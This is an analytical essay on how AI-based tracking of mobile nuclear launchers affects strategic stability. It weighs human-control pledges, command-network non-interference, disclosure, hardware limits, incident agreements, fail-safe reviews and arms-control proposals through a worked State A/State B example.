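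There is still a good case for pledging not to automate nuclear launch. Governments give up little by making the pledge, and it gives an officer who opposes automation something to cite. It also rules out a step that would alarm rivals. The former head of US Strategic Command showed this when he described how he would respond to a fully automated North Korean force. But the pledge may forbid something nobody was going to do. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that no government is likely to hand a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later, and that arms racing and miscalculation are the real dangers.

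### A person can order a first strike

State A's human-control pledge doesn't address State B's main fear. The pledge covers who may fire State A's nuclear weapons, while State B is worried about how many of its own launchers would survive an attack. State A's president could study the tracker's list of 60 positions, consult the cabinet and personally order the strike without breaking the pledge. If the strike used conventional missiles, a purely nuclear pledge wouldn't apply. The Shenzhen understanding would apply, but it would require only that a human be involved.

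Human control may also come to exist in name only. Isabelle Williams makes this point in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger. She writes that it isn't clear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that they needed it to keep up.

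The pledge is also harder for State B, the frightened state, to keep. State A can wait for a president to decide because its weapons would survive an attack. If *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is right to link dangerous uses of AI to low confidence in retaliation, State A could do more for human control in State B by making State B's launchers safer from attack than by asking it to sign the pledge.

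### Leaving command networks alone

A promise not to interfere with NC3 bears more directly on State B's ability to retaliate. If both states kept it, State B's surviving crews would be more likely to receive their orders, and its leaders would have less reason to let officers launch on their own authority. CSIS concluded from its crisis games that states will want to disrupt a rival's algorithms but must avoid blinding the rival so badly that they trigger an automatic response.

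Even a would-be attacker could promise to stay out of State B's command network and then break the promise in secret. State B could detect a breach only by finding the intruder. The two states would also have to agree on which systems the promise covered. If State B's command network shares hubs with its conventional forces, State B would have to tell State A which hubs to avoid, and this would give State A a list of targets.

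A mutual promise not to break into each other's command networks would also make any intrusion stronger evidence of a planned first strike. Suppose that 90% of governments planning a first strike would break into State B's network, and that 60% of peaceful governments would too, only to learn whether State B is about to attack. If State B finds an intruder, its estimate that the other government is planning a strike rises from 2% to 3%. If the promise reduced the share of peaceful governments that break in to 20% and left the 90% unchanged, State B would find fewer intruders, but a discovery would raise its estimate from 2% to 8.4%. The promise is probably still worthwhile, provided that the two governments have a way to talk when one catches the other.

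A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a less demanding model. Each country agreed to notify the other at once of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. They had to ask about such signs before drawing conclusions, but neither had to prove that it wasn't spying.

### Whether to reveal the tracker

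State A could also tell State B what the tracking system can do. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this kind of choice. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain politically, because other states take the capability into account, but it may lose the military benefit once its rival finds a countermeasure. For instance, if State A's software recognises launchers by the heat of their engines, State B could defeat it with insulating covers as soon as it learned this.

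Disclosure can also alarm the other state. In the earlier calculation, State B estimated the chance of an attack at 2.4%, and its threshold for raising the alert was 5% if the tracker failed and 2% if it worked. A convincing demonstration that the tracker worked would therefore persuade even a calm planner to send out the launchers, while one showing that it failed would persuade even the most worried planner to leave them where they were.

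State A can prove that it can find launchers by naming the positions of a few, but it can't prove that it is unable to find them, because it could make the system fail on purpose during a test. State B therefore has no reason to believe the message that would reassure it. State A's silence is only weak evidence that its tracker works. State B might expect the owner of a feeble tracker to say so, but governments keep feeble systems secret too, out of habit or embarrassment or, as Geist and Lohn suggested, to profit from the rival's fear.

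In the CSIS game, the players who didn't know the extent of Purple State's AI wanted the two sides to understand each other's systems, because they expected this to bring stability. They may have been right about that game, but if one side is hiding an ability to disarm the other, revealing it would frighten the other side. The best time to reveal it is years before a crisis, while State B still has time to buy decoys.

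State A could reveal the system's physical limits but keep its methods secret. It could say how many radar satellites and drones supply data to the software, how often they pass over a given road, and where the ground stations are. State B could check much of this for itself.

### What a rival can check

Limits on software are hard to verify because software is easy to copy, hide and change. Suppose State A promised that its program would ignore nuclear launchers and look only for air-defence vehicles. Even if an inspector confirmed this, State A could load a different version the next day. The program might need only a little further training to recognise launchers. State A would also hesitate to show its code, since State B could use it to design disguises that fool the program.

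Satellites, drone bases and missile units are much easier to watch, because other countries can track satellites in orbit and photograph airfields and missile sites from space. Kimball thinks countries could also use their own remote intelligence to verify a freeze on nuclear launchers. He proposes that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep their strategic (long-range) launchers at present numbers, which he gives as fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, 550 for China (including silos without missiles) and about 96 for Britain and France together.

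The time it takes to break a promise matters as much as the chance of being caught. State A could restore a deleted program within minutes and bring drones back to the border within hours, but it would need years to replace a satellite network. State B would have time to respond to new satellites, so a limit on them protects it even if it doubts State A's sincerity.

Hardware limits also have gaps. State A might buy radar images from private companies, so a limit on its own satellites would have to cover purchased data too. Better software can also extract more from the same images, so a limit that kept most launchers safe in 2026 might not in 2030. A limit on how often any sensor may pass over a launcher's patrol area would stay effective longer, because images don't show where a vehicle went between them, though very good software might estimate it.

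### Where trackers operate, and when

State A could keep its drones a fixed distance from the garages and its short-range missiles far enough away that a launcher would have time to move. State B could see both on radar or in satellite pictures. These limits would also give State B some warning, because State A would have to break them visibly before an attack.

State A's generals would object that the drones also provide warning of a launch by State B. If State A keeps them away during a crisis, it will know less about whether the launchers are moving, and may itself assume an attack is coming. Moving missiles to the rear would make them less useful against a conventional invasion, and defending against one may be why State A's allies wanted them nearby. A rule that applied only to sudden increases would have fewer drawbacks. State A could keep flying its usual patrols and promise to tell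 State B before adding any near nuclear sites.

Advance notice of military exercises helps other states recognise routine training. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, European and North American states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops. States could also give notice of AI tests, for example when State A plans to test software that gathers dozens of drones over one area at once. But an attacker could announce an exercise and use it as cover, so State B should give more weight to what it detects than to the notice. If State A announces a test with 20 drones and State B detects 200 cruise missiles approaching, the notice should not reassure State B.

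### Accidents with autonomous weapons

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of close encounters between their ships and aircraft. They promised not to aim weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks and to signal certain manoeuvres, but they didn't limit the size of either navy. The two navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

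Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, with a forum for sharing information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. The agreement might require an uncrewed ship to show that no one is aboard and to keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, and might require its owner to hand over the system's records after an accident.

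That duty matters because a message alone would soon lose its value. In the earlier example, State B's estimate of the chance of an attack rose to 34% after an unexplained shot and fell to 6% when State A withdrew the ship. Suppose an agreement expects every government to send a message disowning an accidental shot. If half of all attackers would send one to gain time, and 95% of governments that weren't attacking would also send one, the message alone would lower the estimate only from 34% to 21%. The records would be more convincing, but they might also reveal how the weapon chooses its targets, and State A's navy would probably resist handing them over.

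The United States and China took a step in this direction after a summit in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Such a channel would have been useful after the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, if American officials had been willing to ask about the manifest before planning to board.

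### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that a country's nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews: that a system behaves largely as its designers intended, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She adds that the builders of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review would have to bring the two groups together.

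A review is attractive mainly because a government can carry it out alone, without trusting anyone. It would also serve the government's own interest, and the rival would benefit too, because it is one of the most likely victims of an accidental launch.

A review does little for a state that fears deliberate attack, and it may make that state go on alert more readily. In the earlier calculation, State B lost 1 point by going on alert, partly because of the risk of an accident. If a review cut that loss to 0.5, the threshold for an alert against a working tracker would fall from 2% to 1%. Each alert would be safer, but State A might see only that the launchers were leaving their garages more often.

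### The Rome declaration and the Arms Control Association

More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican's summer estate from 14 to 16 July 2026 and issued the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome declaration. *Humanity at the Threshold* calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, and an end to cyber operations against NC3. It also calls on governments to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from launch on warning.

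The declaration binds no government, and a treaty against "reckless" integration would have to define "reckless". *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security research group, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on what followed.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and spoke at the meeting, wants nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. These are automatic barriers that stop AI from setting off nuclear escalation without human approval. Software that helps with early warning, for example, would have no physical connection to launch controls. He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, either before or during a war. In September 2026 the association repeated the call for firebreaks and for a commitment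 to human control, preferably a binding one. It also asked for regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and a shift away from plans for prompt retaliation. It is now working with the European Leadership Network and a Berkeley laboratory on specific options (European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*).

Firebreaks would be an improvement on a pledge alone, since engineers can build and test a physical gap between two systems. But they wouldn't help a president who believes a false warning from the disconnected software. Governments that wouldn't vote for a resolution on human oversight are unlikely to let outside auditors into their command systems, so reports by the states themselves seem a more realistic start.

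Kimball names AI tracking of nuclear forces, along with loitering autonomous weapons, as a reason a state might strike first or build more weapons. But neither his list nor the Rome declaration specifically limits tracking. Nearly all the proposals concern AI inside a state's own nuclear system, while State B fears AI in another state's intelligence service.

### What State B can do for itself

State B can reduce its vulnerability without waiting for State A's promises. Building more launchers is the simplest way, but it helps least against the danger that most worries State B's planners, a breakthrough that exposes every launcher. In the case with a 10% chance of such a breakthrough, doubling the force from 60 launchers to 120 would leave the chance of losing everything at about 10%. If State B instead bought a few submarines, with an 80% chance that at least one would survive whatever happened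 to the launchers, that chance would fall to about 2%.

Decoys, netting and disguised lorries threaten nobody, unlike extra missiles. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that threatened states may be able to use the same new technologies to restore the balance. For example, State B could use AI to plan patrols that are hard for a tracker to predict. Hardened communications would let State B's leaders wait without fearing that their order would never arrive.

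However, concealment conflicts with arms control. State A can't count launchers that look like ordinary lorries, so it couldn't verify Kimball's freeze on a force that State B had hidden well. State B could let State A count the launchers as they leave the factory, before they disperse on the roads. State A would then know how many launchers there were but not where they were, which is roughly what a stable balance requires.

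State A would benefit as much as State B from an end to launch on warning. State B could give up the option at little risk if it first dispersed its launchers and repaired its communications, because it would then lose very little by waiting for the first explosions. But giving it up while most of its launchers still sat in known garages would make a first strike more attractive.

### Three changes to State A's tracker

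Suppose State A wants to calm State B without scrapping the system. It could reduce the number of satellites and drones so that no sensor passes over a launcher more than once an hour. Suppose also that a launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour and State A's missile flies for ten minutes. If State A knows where the launcher is when it fires the missile, the launcher could be anywhere within about 7 kilometres of that point when the missile lands. If the last sighting was an hour before firing, the distance is about 47 kilometres and the area is 49 times as large, though roads would shrink both areas. Assume that this raises State B's estimate of survivors from 6 to 30 and cuts the benefit of an early alert from 50 points to 25. State A would also be giving up something valuable to make this promise, and promises of that kind lower the estimate of a planned attack to 1.0%.

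State A could instead keep the whole system but leave the extra drones at home during a crisis. State B's analysts thought that 90% of governments planning an attack, and 10% of other governments, would move the drones close to the launch sites. Based on those figures, if the drones stay at home, the estimated chance that State A is planning an attack falls from 2.4% to 0.3%. The number of survivors doesn't change. The 0.3% is probably too low, because an attacker that could rely on satellites alone might also leave its drones at home.

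Finally, State A could program the software to ignore nuclear launchers. If it did, many more launchers would survive an attack, at least until it changed the program back. But State B couldn't verify the change, so none of its estimates would change.

| Change | Survivors, in State B's estimate | Chance that State A plans a first strike | Threshold for an alert | Does State B raise the alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
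| None | 6 | 2.4% | 2% | Yes |
| Fewer sensors | 30 | 1.0% | 4% | No |
| No extra drones in a crisis | 6 | 0.3% | 2% | No |
| Software ignores launchers | 6 | 2.4% | 2% | Yes |

State A's engineers would probably recommend the software change because it is quick, cheap and easy to reverse, but State B would ignore it for the same reasons. Reducing the number of sensors would reassure State B most, but State A would also lose sight of air-defence vehicles and troop movements that have nothing to do with nuclear war. Half of all peaceful governments were assumed to refuse to do this, and the true share may well be higher. State A would give up much less by holding back the drones, but it would have to keep doing so during a crisis, when its commanders most want to know where the launchers are.
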